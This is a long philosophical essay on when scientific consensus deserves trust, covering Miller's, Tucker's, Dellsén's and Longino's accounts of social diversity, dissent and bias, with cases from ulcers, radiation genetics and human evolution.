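# Which kinds of social diversity make scientific agreement trustworthy

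## When agreement among scientists is evidence

A scientific consensus is very wide agreement on a claim within a community of researchers, even if a few dissent. Courts, governments and the public often treat such agreement as a sign that the claim is true, and bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change write consensus statements for others to rely on. Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another, ask when that reliance makes sense. Several hold that agreement deserves more trust when the people who agree differ in background, values, politics, funding or institutional position, though not all agree on which differences matter or why.

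Laypeople have to rely on what experts tell them about science because, as Dellsén observes in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, they lack both the evidence and the skill to analyse it. Working scientists are not much better off, since no single researcher can review all the evidence behind a large theory. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed a test for someone who does not know whether a claim is true, has no independent way to find out, and can see only that the experts agree. He returned to the test in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024).

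A simpler rule would be to trust any consensus that is properly scientific. The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defend versions of this rule because they think science, despite its faults, is the most reliable guide a layperson has. Miller thinks the rule is too permissive. Early in 2020, the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK, and ministers at first held off imposing them. Two House of Commons committees later blamed the delay on "a degree of groupthink". Miller concedes that the committees had the benefit of hindsight, but he accepts their main point that officials should question the reasoning behind a consensus before acting on it.

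### Knowledge and its rivals

Miller's test is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese and sees a hole under the cupboard concludes that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains all three. Similarly, Miller calls a consensus knowledge-based when the best available explanation for the researchers' agreement is that they know what they agree on. Like any inference to the best explanation, this one can fail.

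He uses "knowledge" and "agreement" loosely enough to fit real science. A theory need only be approximately true to count as knowledge, as Newton's mechanics is. Members agree on a claim when they let it stand as the group's position and reason from it, whatever each privately believes. Some eighteenth-century researchers thought that caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, really existed, while others thought it a convenient device, but all of them used it in their reasoning.

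Scientists may agree because they know something, but there are three other possible explanations. One is luck. A person who reads the time off a stopped watch may be right, but would have been wrong at almost any other moment. A field can be lucky in a similar way if researchers accept a theory only because nobody has thought of an alternative they would have preferred. If the theory is true, they are right by chance, and they would have agreed just as firmly had it been false.

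The next rival explanation for agreement is what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, where something systematically misleads the people who agree. The available evidence may be misleading, or they may share a bias that would have led them to the same view whether or not it was true. Different biases can also lead different people to the same falsehood. Miller reserves the term "epistemic misfortune" for errors that people have almost no chance of correcting unaided, and he uses Charles Darwin to illustrate the distinction. Darwin assumed that the peoples he called savages were mentally inferior to Europeans, and Miller doubts that an upper-class Victorian could have seen them otherwise. Darwin also thought women mentally inferior to men, but he knew women whose abilities matched men's, so Miller counts that as an ordinary bias that reflection might have corrected. The two kinds of error are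 hard to tell apart in practice, and an outsider looking at a current consensus will rarely be able to do so.

The last rival explanation is that people reached agreement for ends other than truth. Miller's example is *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, which the US National Academy of Sciences published in 1956, when nuclear tests had made fallout a public worry. The philosopher and historian John Beatty, in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), studied how the geneticists on the panel reached their common position. The report presented an agreed view on central matters such as how much mutation different radiation doses would probably cause. According to Dellsén's summary of Beatty's findings, it concealed how much the members disagreed about the degree of uncertainty and how to calculate the results.

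*Of Epistemes and Insects* (2026) relays a later account of the main dispute by one of those members, James Crow. The panel could not agree whether to estimate the risk using "genetic load", the loss of Darwinian fitness that harmful mutations cause in a population. Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with fitness. Hermann Muller, who had helped to develop the argument, saw the difficulty but knew no other way to estimate the total harm far into the future. The final text was a compromise that both sides could sign.

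Miller, following Beatty, says the geneticists presented a united front because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim radiation safety as their own subject, and because they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Beatty, quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, compares experts who present a united front to parents who settle their differences out of their children's hearing. He adds that experts without a good track record have the most reason to play down their disputes. The panel's published summary admitted some differences over exact numerical values but denied any over fundamental conclusions. Because readers could not tell how deep the differences went, they could not judge how strongly the signatures supported those conclusions.

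The concealment may also have been bad strategy. Dellsén argues that open disagreement on neighbouring questions gives outsiders a reason to trust experts where they do agree. A group that settles on unjustified views probably agrees too easily, and would have agreed about the neighbouring questions as well. Disagreement about other theories makes a consensus stronger evidence that its theory is justified, provided that such disagreement is more likely when the theory is justified than when it is not. The mathematics does not guarantee this condition, but Dellsén defends it as a reasonable assumption about how groups behave, and it seems fair for questions within a single field.

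### Miller's three conditions

To rule out rival explanations for agreement, Miller requires that the parties share standards, that several kinds of evidence seem to converge, and that the people who agree be socially diverse.

Shared standards ensure that people who appear to agree have accepted the same claim. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document, but on one analysis it succeeded partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different readings. Such an agreement cannot rest on shared knowledge, because the parties have not accepted the same claim. Miller does not require the parties to a consensus to think alike in every respect. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in incompatible ways all use the same mathematics and test it in the same way. They agree on what the mathematics implies for observation,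 but their consensus does not extend to what it implies about the nature of reality.

The demand for several kinds of evidence rests on a familiar idea about experiments. If a pattern appears under microscopes of different designs, a fault in any one instrument is unlikely to have produced it. Similarly, a consensus on whether a chemical is harmful is stronger when it draws on both animal studies and studies of human populations. Miller asks only that the evidence *seem* to converge, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. He thinks it would be unrealistic to ask for more, because researchers have many methods for weighing mixed evidence, all of which require judgement and can give different answers.

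That judgement is his reason for adding social diversity. People produce and weigh evidence, and their background affects how they do it, so something they have in common may be what makes the evidence appear to converge. Miller's thought experiment is a body of reassuring research on passive smoking that turns out to have tobacco money behind it. Some influences are easy to foresee, and there one can look for particular people who escape them. Others nobody has thought of. Miller compares diversity here to the design of a randomised trial, which has to control for unknown factors as well as known ones. The comparison flatters diversity somewhat. Randomisation balances unknown factors on average by design, and nobody assigns scientists to a consensus at random. (A stricter relative of this condition, from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, requires that those who agree share no property except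 knowledge that could explain their agreement.)

All three conditions come in degrees, and the better a consensus meets them, the more likely it is to be knowledge-based. Miller uses this point to answer the objection that science produced good theories for centuries while it excluded most of humanity. He replies that such communities were less diverse but not wholly uniform, and that some of their agreements may have been less secure than people thought. The reply is reasonable, but Miller offers no scale for any of the conditions and no rule for trading one against another, so two careful people could apply his test to the same consensus and trust it to different degrees.

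The philosopher Jacob Stegenga denies that social diversity is needed. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga would judge a consensus by whether the process behind it considered all the available evidence, limited how freely assessors could interpret it, and applied several criteria of quality. Diversity tends to accompany the first and third of these, but Stegenga prefers to limit interpretation through more rigorous methods of assessment, and he warns that too much diversity makes interpretation looser. This is partly persuasive as advice to a scientific panel. It helps a layperson less, because someone who cannot assess the evidence usually cannot assess the rigour of the methods either, but may be able to find out who paid for the work. Miller's own second condition is also hard for a layperson to apply, though less so, because they must recognise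 that the evidence is of several kinds and seems to converge, and they will often have to take even that on trust.

Miller cautions that a consensus that fails his conditions may still be true, and its members may have good reasons for holding it. The failure means only that their agreement gives an outsider no additional reason to believe the claim. Someone who discovers that a panel was one-sided therefore needs other grounds for believing its conclusion, but hasn't learned that the conclusion is wrong.

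### Kinds of diversity

"Social diversity" covers several kinds of difference that need not occur together. Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, defines it as differences in moral and political values, or in social location, such as gender, race and nationality. She separates it from cognitive diversity, which consists of differences in research style, skill, perspective or access to evidence. Miller's examples of social diversity add differences in who pays for the research and in whether researchers work in the public or the private sector.

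Together, these give four kinds of social diversity. Demographic diversity is difference in sex, ethnicity, nationality, class, age and the like. Value and political diversity is difference in what people think good or just, and in the parties and policies they favour. Funding diversity is difference in where the money comes from. Institutional diversity is difference in type of employer and in professional standing. A junior university lecturer and a company's head of research differ in both, even if the same foundation funds them. A committee with equal numbers of men and women from a dozen countries, all paid by one firm, has demographic diversity but no funding diversity. None of the four kinds guarantees cognitive diversity. Rolin notes that even philosophers who favour social diversity grant that it does not automatically bring new perspectives.

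The word "diverse" is also ambiguous, whichever attribute one counts. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three senses. A group can be diverse because its members are spread evenly across the categories, because it mirrors some wider population, or because few of its members belong to the group that people treat as the norm. These senses can conflict. An all-female panel in a field where men are the norm has no diversity in the first sense and the maximum in the third. The second sense can be a poor guide for someone who suspects a shared bias, since a panel that mirrors a prejudiced population will probably be prejudiced too.

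### Two jobs for diversity

Diversity might improve an inquiry while it is still running, or it might help an outsider judge an agreement that already exists. Miller credits a version of this distinction to the philosopher Luca Gasparri, who separates the conditions that lead a community towards the truth from the signs that it has got there. The philosopher Helen Longino and the historian Naomi Oreskes concentrate on the process and the criticism that varied participants bring to it, while Miller concentrates on the finished agreement. He once treated these approaches as competitors, but in the 2024 book he calls them complementary, partly because anyone applying either one examines many of the same facts.

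Discussion among different people may expose mistakes, but it also means that their final opinions are no longer independent evidence. A hundred researchers who have all yielded to the same persuasive colleague provide less evidence than a hundred who reached the same conclusion separately. Agreement can also become a less reliable sign of knowledge once scientists try to produce it. The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes that a claim is safe from future revision when at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it, but he repeatedly warns that scientists themselves should not aim at that figure. If they did, Miller adds, they might reach it by coercion or by silencing dissent.

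### A hard case

Some claims to knowledge are uncontroversial, such as textbook nuclear physics or the use of insulin for type 1 diabetes. For Miller, the hard cases are those in which people see the science as unsettled, companies stand to gain or lose a great deal, political camps have taken sides, or the predictions concern long-term trends. His examples include climate change and vaccination, but the description also fits the dispute over AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster caused by AI systems. Researchers have no settled consensus on how likely such a disaster is. The predictions concern systems that do not yet exist, and there is no record of similar catastrophes to compare them with. AI companies also have very large sums at stake in what the public and governments believe. Miller holds that when a controversy is genuine, no one may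 credit the community as a whole with knowledge, so his test cannot be applied to the whole field here. It can still be applied to the agreement among people who consider catastrophe a serious possibility, and to the agreement among those who dismiss it, by asking what else the members of each camp have in common.

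## Agreement among people who share no common bias

Asking what else the members of a camp have in common relies on an argument with three premises. First, a person's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Second, people who share a leader, a funder or an ideology may not meet this condition, because what they share could have led them to the same view whether or not it was true. Third, when people share nothing of that kind, their separate errors would lead many of them to the same false view only by an unlikely coincidence. If all this is right, a large and varied group probably agrees because its members know the claim is true. Most of the controversy concerns the third premise.

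### What a second expert adds

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion gains no further reason to accept it by learning that a thousand followers share it. This holds even if the guru is usually right, because his followers are right on exactly the same occasions as he is. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when another person repeats it uncritically.

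Goldman supports the point with Bayesian reasoning, in which the strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an expert accepts 80 per cent of the true claims put to her and 20 per cent of the false ones. Her acceptance is then four times as likely if the claim is true. If a second expert agrees with her, his agreement multiplies that four by the chance that he would agree if she were right, divided by the chance that he would agree if she were wrong. A blind follower's agreement adds nothing, because both chances are 1. A follower who agrees with her only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if he does so equally often whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if he would agree 80 per cent of the time when she was right and 40 per cent when she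 was wrong, his agreement would double the strength of the evidence.

The second expert need not be completely independent of the first. He may have run a separate experiment, or he may have heard the claim from her, thought of objections she had missed, and found that they failed. His agreement then counts because the objections might have succeeded. Miller objects that Goldman's requirement undervalues critical discussion and the division of labour in science. Goldman seems to answer the point about discussion by allowing for agreement after criticism, but the division of labour is harder for him to accommodate. A researcher who trusts a colleague's measurement adds no evidence for it, yet a group that works this way may learn far more than its members could alone.

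The philosopher David Coady raises a different objection in *When experts disagree*. He denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and thinks the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One can see how the principle might fail when a follower has chosen the guru carefully from among several candidates, because that choice gives a layperson some reason to think the guru reliable, even if the follower never questions him afterwards. But this is evidence only to the extent that the followers chose well, and a thousand of them add little if they all chose him on the same friend's recommendation.

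The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that a layperson should assume experts are independent until something suggests otherwise. Goldman rejected this because, even if two people in one field have never influenced each other, very often some third expert has influenced both. A layperson can rarely trace such influences directly. They can more easily find out whether the people who agree had the same teachers, employers or creed, which is why differences among those people become relevant.

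### Tucker's three conditions

Aviezer Tucker, as Miller reads him, extends Goldman's idea from individuals to groups within a community, such as disciplines and schools of thought. Tucker holds that shared knowledge best explains a consensus if nobody coerced the people who agree, if nothing else they share could explain their agreement, and if there are enough of them. He calls a group that meets the second condition "uniquely heterogeneous". Soviet biologists who accepted Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation fail the first condition, since those who rejected it risked being sent to the Gulag.

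Tucker compares unique heterogeneity to a controlled experiment. If the members of a test group share nothing except the treatment, an experimenter can attribute an effect to the treatment. Similarly, if people who agree share no ideology, interest or relationship of power, an observer can attribute their agreement to knowledge. The analogy has the same weakness as Miller's comparison of diversity with a randomised trial, because nobody assigns scientists to the group.

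Group size matters because small groups are rarely varied enough. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's example of four scientists who agree: a professor, her assistant, her former student, and an untenured colleague who needs her vote. Tucker thinks that several hundred people from different places, institutions and professions are usually enough. When only a handful of people understand a topic, they may well have knowledge of it, but an outsider cannot infer this from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning instead.

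Tucker's main illustration is evolution. Those who accept Darwin's theory include secular people and believers of many faiths. He describes creationists as biblical fundamentalists, almost all of them American Protestants, and adds that many American Protestants accept evolution. This supports his case because it suggests that a particular way of reading Genesis separates the two sides more than Protestantism or nationality does. Goldman reaches the same verdict for a different reason. He would not advise a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions. Neither philosopher doubted evolution beforehand, so the example illustrates their conditions but is a weak test of them.

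The conditions are harder to apply where the answer is in dispute. Most scholars reject the claim that Jesus never existed. Godfrey says that some critics portray its proponents as a single group of atheists hostile to Christianity, but he counts Buddhists, practising Christians and admirers of Christianity among them. Whether a group looks uniform depends partly on who describes it, so Tucker's contrast between varied believers and uniform dissenters gives each side a motive to describe itself as varied and its opponents as uniform.

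### Biases that point the same way

The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that knowledge is the most likely explanation of a consensus, even when Tucker's conditions hold. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), as Miller reports, she distinguishes a theory's empirical success from everything else that draws scientists to it, such as ideology, pride or a taste for simplicity. She argues that these other influences have often happened to favour one theory, and so produced a consensus, while a rival theory also had empirical successes.

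Miller offers stomach ulcers as a case of this kind. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. In fact bacteria caused them, and some researchers had said so throughout. Miller finds several independent reasons why the mistake lasted:

- In 1954 a prominent scientist named Palmer published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower standing.
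- Accepted physiology implied that bacteria could not live in so acidic a place as the stomach.
- Drug companies had patents on antacids until 1994. Patients with a chronic illness would go on buying these, whereas a single course of antibiotics would cure an infection.

In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and then curing himself with antibiotics. He and his collaborator Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

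The ulcer case is a good example of a mistaken consensus, but it is less clearly a coincidence among people with nothing in common. Palmer's paper and the textbook view of the stomach could have influenced every specialist in the field. Goldman would already tell an outsider to discount opinions that merely echoed Palmer's, and Tucker could say that deference to Palmer was the shared property that explained the agreement. Only the commercial interest looks like a bias peculiar to one group, and other philosophers explain the episode without mentioning that interest. Paul Thagard argues that the bacterial theory was not coherent enough as an explanation until the mid-1980s, while Kevin Zollman blames a combination of extreme views and rapid sharing of information. Miller answers that neither gives a reason for leaving out money and status.

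Miller also argues more generally that people with many interests and opinions are almost bound to agree on something, whatever divides them. In his survey of the debate, he observes that leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and he denies that their agreement makes the view any more credible. Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014. The example also has a weakness, since these leaders have at least their orthodoxy in common.

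Tucker's original answer to Solomon was probabilistic. Let C stand for the consensus, K for shared knowledge, and B1 to Bn for different biases, each common to one subgroup. Tucker takes Solomon to be committed to this inequality:

P(C|B1) × P(C|B2) × … × P(C|Bn) > P(C|K)

The left side is the chance that all the subgroups would arrive at the consensus view, each because of its own bias. The right side is the chance that the community would agree if it had knowledge. Tucker replies that the inequality could hold only if every bias made agreement very likely and knowledge made it very unlikely, and he finds both implausible. Because the subgroups' chances are multiplied, the left side shrinks as the number of biases grows. If each bias has a 0.8 chance of leading its subgroup to the consensus view, the chance that all do so is 0.51 for three subgroups and 0.11 for ten.

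Even if Tucker is right about the inequality, which explanation is better also depends on how widespread knowledge and bias are in the field to begin with. Where bias is common and knowledge is rare, bias could still be the better explanation of a consensus, even though knowledge, when present, would be more likely to produce one.

Miller disputes both of Tucker's suppositions. Several biases may all pull strongly in one direction, as he thinks they did over ulcers. Knowledge may also fail to produce agreement, because researchers misunderstand one another, communicate badly or have personal rivalries. His most interesting reply is that Tucker's product gives the chance of unanimity, which is low for any large group. If 100 people are each 95 per cent likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.006, but the chance that at least 90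 accept it is about 0.99. Since there can be a consensus despite a few dissenters, Miller concludes that Tucker's product makes accidental consensus look far rarer than it is.

The reply is correct within limits. Its calculation assumes that the hundred people decide independently. If they all copied one leader who was 95 per cent likely to accept the claim, the probability of unanimity would be 0.95 rather than 0.006. The result also depends heavily on the 95 per cent figure. If each person were 80 per cent likely to accept the claim, the chance that 90 or more would do so would fall below 0.01. For ten subgroups that each have a 0.8 chance of accepting the claim, Miller's point raises the chance of a consensus from 0.11 to 0.38 if a consensus may leave out one subgroup. That is a real difference, but a community with knowledge would also find it easier to reach 90 per cent agreement than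 100, so the right side of the inequality rises as well.

Tucker may not need unanimity anyway. In the passages from his book *Our Knowledge of the Past* that Godfrey quotes, he says that some dissent does not matter if those who agree are varied enough and a bias explains the dissent. Separate biases probably favor the same conclusion more often than Tucker's product suggests, but less often as the number of separately biased groups grows. An outsider should therefore trust agreement among three interest groups much less than agreement among ten.

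### Influences nobody has named

On questions about gender, Miller wants both men and women among those who agree, because he expects people's gender to affect their views. His comparison with randomised trials shows that he also relies on diversity to guard against influences nobody expects. But it is unclear whether anyone can say what counts as diverse without first naming an influence to guard against.

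Any group of scientists has countless properties in common. They are alive at the same time, have spent years in training, and have an interest in their field's reputation. They also differ in countless ways, such as shoe size, that nobody would count as diversity. To decide which similarities are worrying and which differences are reassuring, one needs at least a rough idea of what might have caused the agreement. Tucker's definition depends on such an idea, because it concerns properties that *could explain* the agreement. Unlike a randomised trial, it requires an observer to search for such properties, and an observer who finds none cannot be sure that none exist.

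Broad diversity still gives some protection against unknown influences. An unnoticed influence may spread through a country, a church or a type of employer, in which case it would reach only some members of a varied group. Such diversity gives no protection against an influence that spreads through something all the members share, such as the training required to enter the field.

Variety is also valuable because different groups often work with different evidence, a reason that does not depend on naming a rival explanation. Nineteenth-century French physicists and chemists preferred abstract mathematics, while their English counterparts liked mechanical models and diagrams. The sociologist Harry Collins found that American and Italian physicists interpreted gravitational-wave data by different standards. Miller concludes that Tucker's heterogeneity is an imperfect stand-in for variety of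 evidence, since groups that differ socially may all use the same methods. In his own conditions, he therefore requires varied evidence separately from social diversity.

### A threshold of 95 per cent

Peter Vickers proposes a very strict test meant to spare laypeople most of these questions. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) advises them to ignore the scientific evidence and ask only whether 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call the claim a scientific fact. In Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he adds that these scientists must be willing to state the claim without hedging, and he explains diversity as a substantial variety of perspectives. He maintains that no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned.

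In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher Mario Alai asks why such a test should work. According to Alai, Vickers's explanation is that science rewards criticism, so if doubt were still reasonable, well over 5 per cent of scientists would express it. But Vickers admits that scientists may also agree because others do, and he ultimately relies on the historical record. Alai finds this insufficient because if 95 per cent of scientists could agree for reasons unconnected with truth, the test's past success would be a poor guide to the next case.

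Alai suggests that successful risky predictions may supply the missing reason. Astronomers who used Newton's theory predicted Neptune's position to within one degree, and he puts the chance of such an accurate prediction from a false theory at about 1 in 180. This could explain why physicists came to trust Newton. But a layperson who follows the reasoning is already assessing the scientific evidence, and Vickers wanted to make that unnecessary.

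The percentage is hard to establish. Alai notes that it depends on which scientists count as competent, although he thinks an approximate figure will often do. Vickers hopes to found an institute that would survey scientists. Coda Story reports that his trial run got a high response rate, but the question was about the colour of grass, and respondents argued about whether colour is an objective property. The answers were almost worthless as a measure of agreement. Past agreement is even harder to measure. Vickers holds that every widely accepted claim that scientists later gave up was still disputed by at least 6 per cent or so of specialists. It is hard to see how anyone could now find out whether 4 or 8 per cent of specialists dissented about stomach acid in 1970.

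### When dissent strengthens a majority

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that 100 per cent agreement among experts often gives a layperson less reason to trust a theory than 95 per cent agreement does. His earlier argument concerned disagreement on neighbouring questions, while this one concerns dissent about the agreed theory itself. He considers the possibility of groupthink, in which, once most experts have accepted a theory, nearly all the others adopt the majority view without looking at the evidence. Groupthink would be expected to produce unanimity, and the additional endorsements would be worthless, like those of the guru's followers. A few dissenters make it less likely that groupthink occurred.

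Dellsén gives an example with 100 experts. A layperson already knows that at least 51 of them accept a theory, and assigns groupthink a probability of 0.01. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. About 44 of the 49 should then accept a true theory, for a total of 95. The chance that all 49 accept it is only about 0.006, so if they all do, groupthink becomes a plausible explanation. On Dellsén's figures, the theory is best supported when 95 experts accept it. When all 100 do, it has only about as much support as it would if 86 did.

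Dissent does not always help, however. Dellsén proves that, if independent experts would practically never agree on a false theory, near-agreement is better evidence than unanimity under one condition. Near-agreement must be more likely, relative to unanimity, among independent experts judging a true theory than among experts who follow the majority. He excludes questions that experts are no longer likely to get wrong, such as the shape of the Earth. The level of agreement that gives the strongest evidence depends on how reliable the experts are. If each of the 49 had been 99 per cent likely to accept a true theory, unanimity would have been the most likely outcome and no cause for suspicion.

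Dellsén has in mind cases such as N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that many French physicists accepted in the early twentieth century, apparently because the eminent René Blondlot claimed to have discovered it. Vickers's demand for an international community would have excluded this case. Dellsén also applies the argument to climate change. One well-known study found that, among abstracts in climate journals that took a position on whether humans are causing global warming, 97.1 per cent agreed that they are. Dellsén thinks this is plausibly stronger evidence than 100 per cent would have been. If he is right, people who publicise a few sceptical scientists to cast doubt on the consensus give the public a further reason to accept it.

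Dellsén's argument works well against uncritical conformity, but it does not address coinciding biases, the issue on which Tucker disagrees with Solomon and Miller. His proof treats agreement on a false theory as practically impossible without groupthink, and a consensus like the one Miller describes over ulcers would be a counterexample. He also counts dissenters without considering who they are. Suppose 95 experts declare passive smoking harmless and 5 disagree. If the 5 resemble the rest in every relevant way, their dissent suggests that the experts were free to think for themselves. But if the 5 are the only ones who have never taken tobacco money, their dissent is a reason to distrust the other 95.

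## Diversity as a source of criticism

A dissenter can show outsiders that the majority was free to disagree, and she may also notice a mistake and persuade her colleagues to correct it before they settle on a view. Helen Longino bases her case for diversity on this second possibility. In her theory, critical contextual empiricism, she argues that scientists often fail to notice the assumptions they reason from, and that they need criticism from people who do not share them.

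### Assumptions that go unnoticed

Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, the often unstated beliefs that make the data relevant to it. With different assumptions, the same data may support a different hypothesis or none at all. Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, takes an example from Donna Haraway's work on the history of primatology. A researcher named Carpenter wanted to know what kept order among rhesus monkeys, so he removed the dominant males from a group, but he didn't remove other members as a control. This looks like a reasonable test to someone who already assumes that dominant males keep order, but someone who doesn't will point out that a group might become disorderly after losing any of its members.

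Longino then argues that some background assumptions carry values. According to Rolin, she means assumptions that lead scientists to highlight some socially significant features of their subject over others, or that have social consequences, such as promoting one picture of human agency at the expense of another. A researcher who cares only about the truth can work from such an assumption without knowing it, particularly if all her colleagues share it.

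Longino, quoted in Levisohn (2001), asks what "protects knowledge from being the arbitrary expression of subjective desires". She answers that other people do. Someone with different values is more likely to notice an assumption and ask for a defence of it. Differences in experience may help in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* quotes the philosopher Kristen Intemann, who expects people from different social positions to scrutinise background assumptions more rigorously.

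Varied members are of little use if nobody listens to them, so Longino sets four norms for a scientific community:

- It has recognised public venues for criticism.
- Its members take up criticism, which means that they respond to it and change their views where necessary.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to and that its members share.
- It gives its members "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Race, gender, age and the like do not affect whether people get a hearing, and no view prevails because its supporters have money or power. The equality is tempered because some people know more about a given subject than others.

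For Longino, these norms are part of what makes a claim knowledge. A community may accept a claim once the reasoning behind it has survived criticism from all the perspectives available at the time. A uniform community could meet that condition easily because it would have few perspectives from which to criticize the claim. The fourth norm makes this harder by requiring the community to include people it might otherwise exclude.

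### Hunters and gatherers

In 1983 Longino and the biologist Ruth Doell compared two accounts of how humans evolved. In the "man the hunter" account, men's hunting explains the development of tools and much of human intelligence. Charles Darwin had similarly argued that hunting, fighting and making weapons exercised men's powers of reason and invention. In the "woman the gatherer" account, women were the chief innovators. Pregnancy and breastfeeding put them under greater nutritional stress, and they responded by making tools for digging, for carrying and preparing food, and for defending themselves against predators while gathering.

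Both sides had the same fossils and stones but disagreed about what they showed. Hunter theorists concentrated on stone tools. According to Zihlman (2012), in *The Real Females of Human Evolution*, archaeologists recognise none older than about 2.5 million years, more than a million years after the earliest known hominid bones. If tool use began with stone tools, human ancestors spent more than a million years without tools. Gatherer theorists did not conclude this, because they expected the earliest tools to be sticks, reeds, animal skins and leaves, which leave no trace in the fossil record.

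This made the gatherer account hard to support or refute by digging, but its defenders found other evidence among living foragers. Okruhlik cites work suggesting that women supplied up to 80 per cent of the diet in some societies that anthropologists used to call hunter-gatherers. Zihlman, an anthropologist who helped to develop the gatherer account, also relies heavily on evidence from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees in the Tai Forest of Ivory Coast crack nuts with wooden or stone hammers, and females open more nuts per minute than males. At Fongoli in Senegal, chimpanzees sharpen sticks and use them to kill bushbabies, and females do this almost three times as often as males.

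These observations are evidence about human ancestors only if chimpanzees resemble them. Zihlman thinks they do, because genetic studies date the split between the two lineages to only about five million years ago, and because the Fongoli chimpanzees live in a savanna much like the one early hominids inhabited. She acknowledges that other researchers have criticised using chimpanzees as a model.

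Assumptions about sex also affect how researchers interpret individual fossils. They took the skeleton called Turkana boy to be male because they judged it tall. Zihlman objects that there are few reliable ways to tell the sex of such bones, and she gives "Lucy" only a 50 per cent chance of having been female. Yet she suggests that two skeletons from Malapa in South Africa were a mother and her son, inferring their sexes because the juvenile was larger than the adult. That inference assumes that males were the larger sex, and her suggestion that the two were related comes from her own emphasis on mothers and offspring. A critic who did not share that emphasis would be well placed to question it.

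According to Rolin, the evidence established neither the hunter account nor the gatherer account, and both rested on the assumption that one sex's behaviour was central to the evolution of the whole species. The gatherer account was useful because it revealed that the hunter account rested on such an assumption. Longino's argument therefore does not require the gatherer account to be true.

The history of "Man the Hunter" is more complicated than men producing a biased theory and women correcting it. *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) separates several things that people call by that name. One is Raymond Dart's "killer ape" theory that humans descend from violent predators. The playwright Robert Ardrey made it popular, but many anthropologists had rejected it in the 1950s. Another is a 1966 conference in Chicago, titled *Man the Hunter*,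 whose participants disagreed about a great deal. The resulting volume reported that foragers often depended heavily on plants gathered by women.

Some of the best evidence for the gatherer account came from the "Man the Hunter" symposium. This fits Longino's argument quite well. The facts about women's gathering were already in print when Slocum condemned "a theory that leaves out half the human species" in 1975, but it took critics like her to build a rival account on them.

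The critics have also needed correction. An article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens calls the standard narrative a "just-so story" and points to growing evidence against it from anatomy, physiology, archaeology and the study of living peoples. Venkataraman and colleagues do not try to settle whether the narrative is right, but they argue that recent critics misreport what was said at the conference. For example, one article said the conference volume was the source of the idea that hunting let men show off to potential mates. The idea does not appear there, and it became prominent among anthropologists only in the 1980s and 1990s.

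### Theories that nobody proposed

Okruhlik thinks the origin of a hypothesis matters even if the testing is perfect. A traditional philosopher of science might disagree, on the grounds that careful testing will remove bad ideas, including those that come from prejudice. But scientists can compare a theory only with rivals that somebody has already worked out. Suppose that men in a deeply sexist culture devised every available theory of female behaviour. Impartial testing would then select the best of the sexist theories, which would seem better confirmed with each test it passed, and it could not select a better theory that nobody had proposed.

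Okruhlik gives the example of fertilisation. Biologists long described a passive egg waiting for an active sperm to burrow into it. Photographs of sea urchins published in 1895 showed small projections on the egg's surface extending towards the sperm, but researchers largely ignored them until some began to describe the egg as an active partner. She notes that the newer description was still controversial when she wrote.

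Her argument explains how a field can be right only by luck, as Miller fears. Miller holds that a more diverse community will consider more alternatives, and so is less likely to be right only by luck.

Okruhlik thinks a community that includes women's viewpoints along with others has an advantage in gaining knowledge. She does not claim that women reason differently from men, nor, as some standpoint theorists do, that individual women have such an advantage. Men could in principle have proposed the same hypotheses, but she thinks it was no coincidence that the hypotheses appeared as women gained political power and entered the sciences. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not show how much was due to the presence of women in laboratories and how much to a political movement that also changed men's minds.

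*Biology and Society* (1998), a review in the journal *Dialogue*, finds something right in Okruhlik's argument but objects that her examples often involve "extreme underdetermination", in which the evidence leaves the choice of theory wide open. This objection fairly limits her conclusion, because an unproposed rival is less of a worry where evidence has already ruled out most of the conceivable options. It is also not always enough for someone to propose the right theory. Researchers had already proposed that bacteria cause ulcers when Palmer's 1954 paper seemed to refute the idea, and the field then neglected it for decades.

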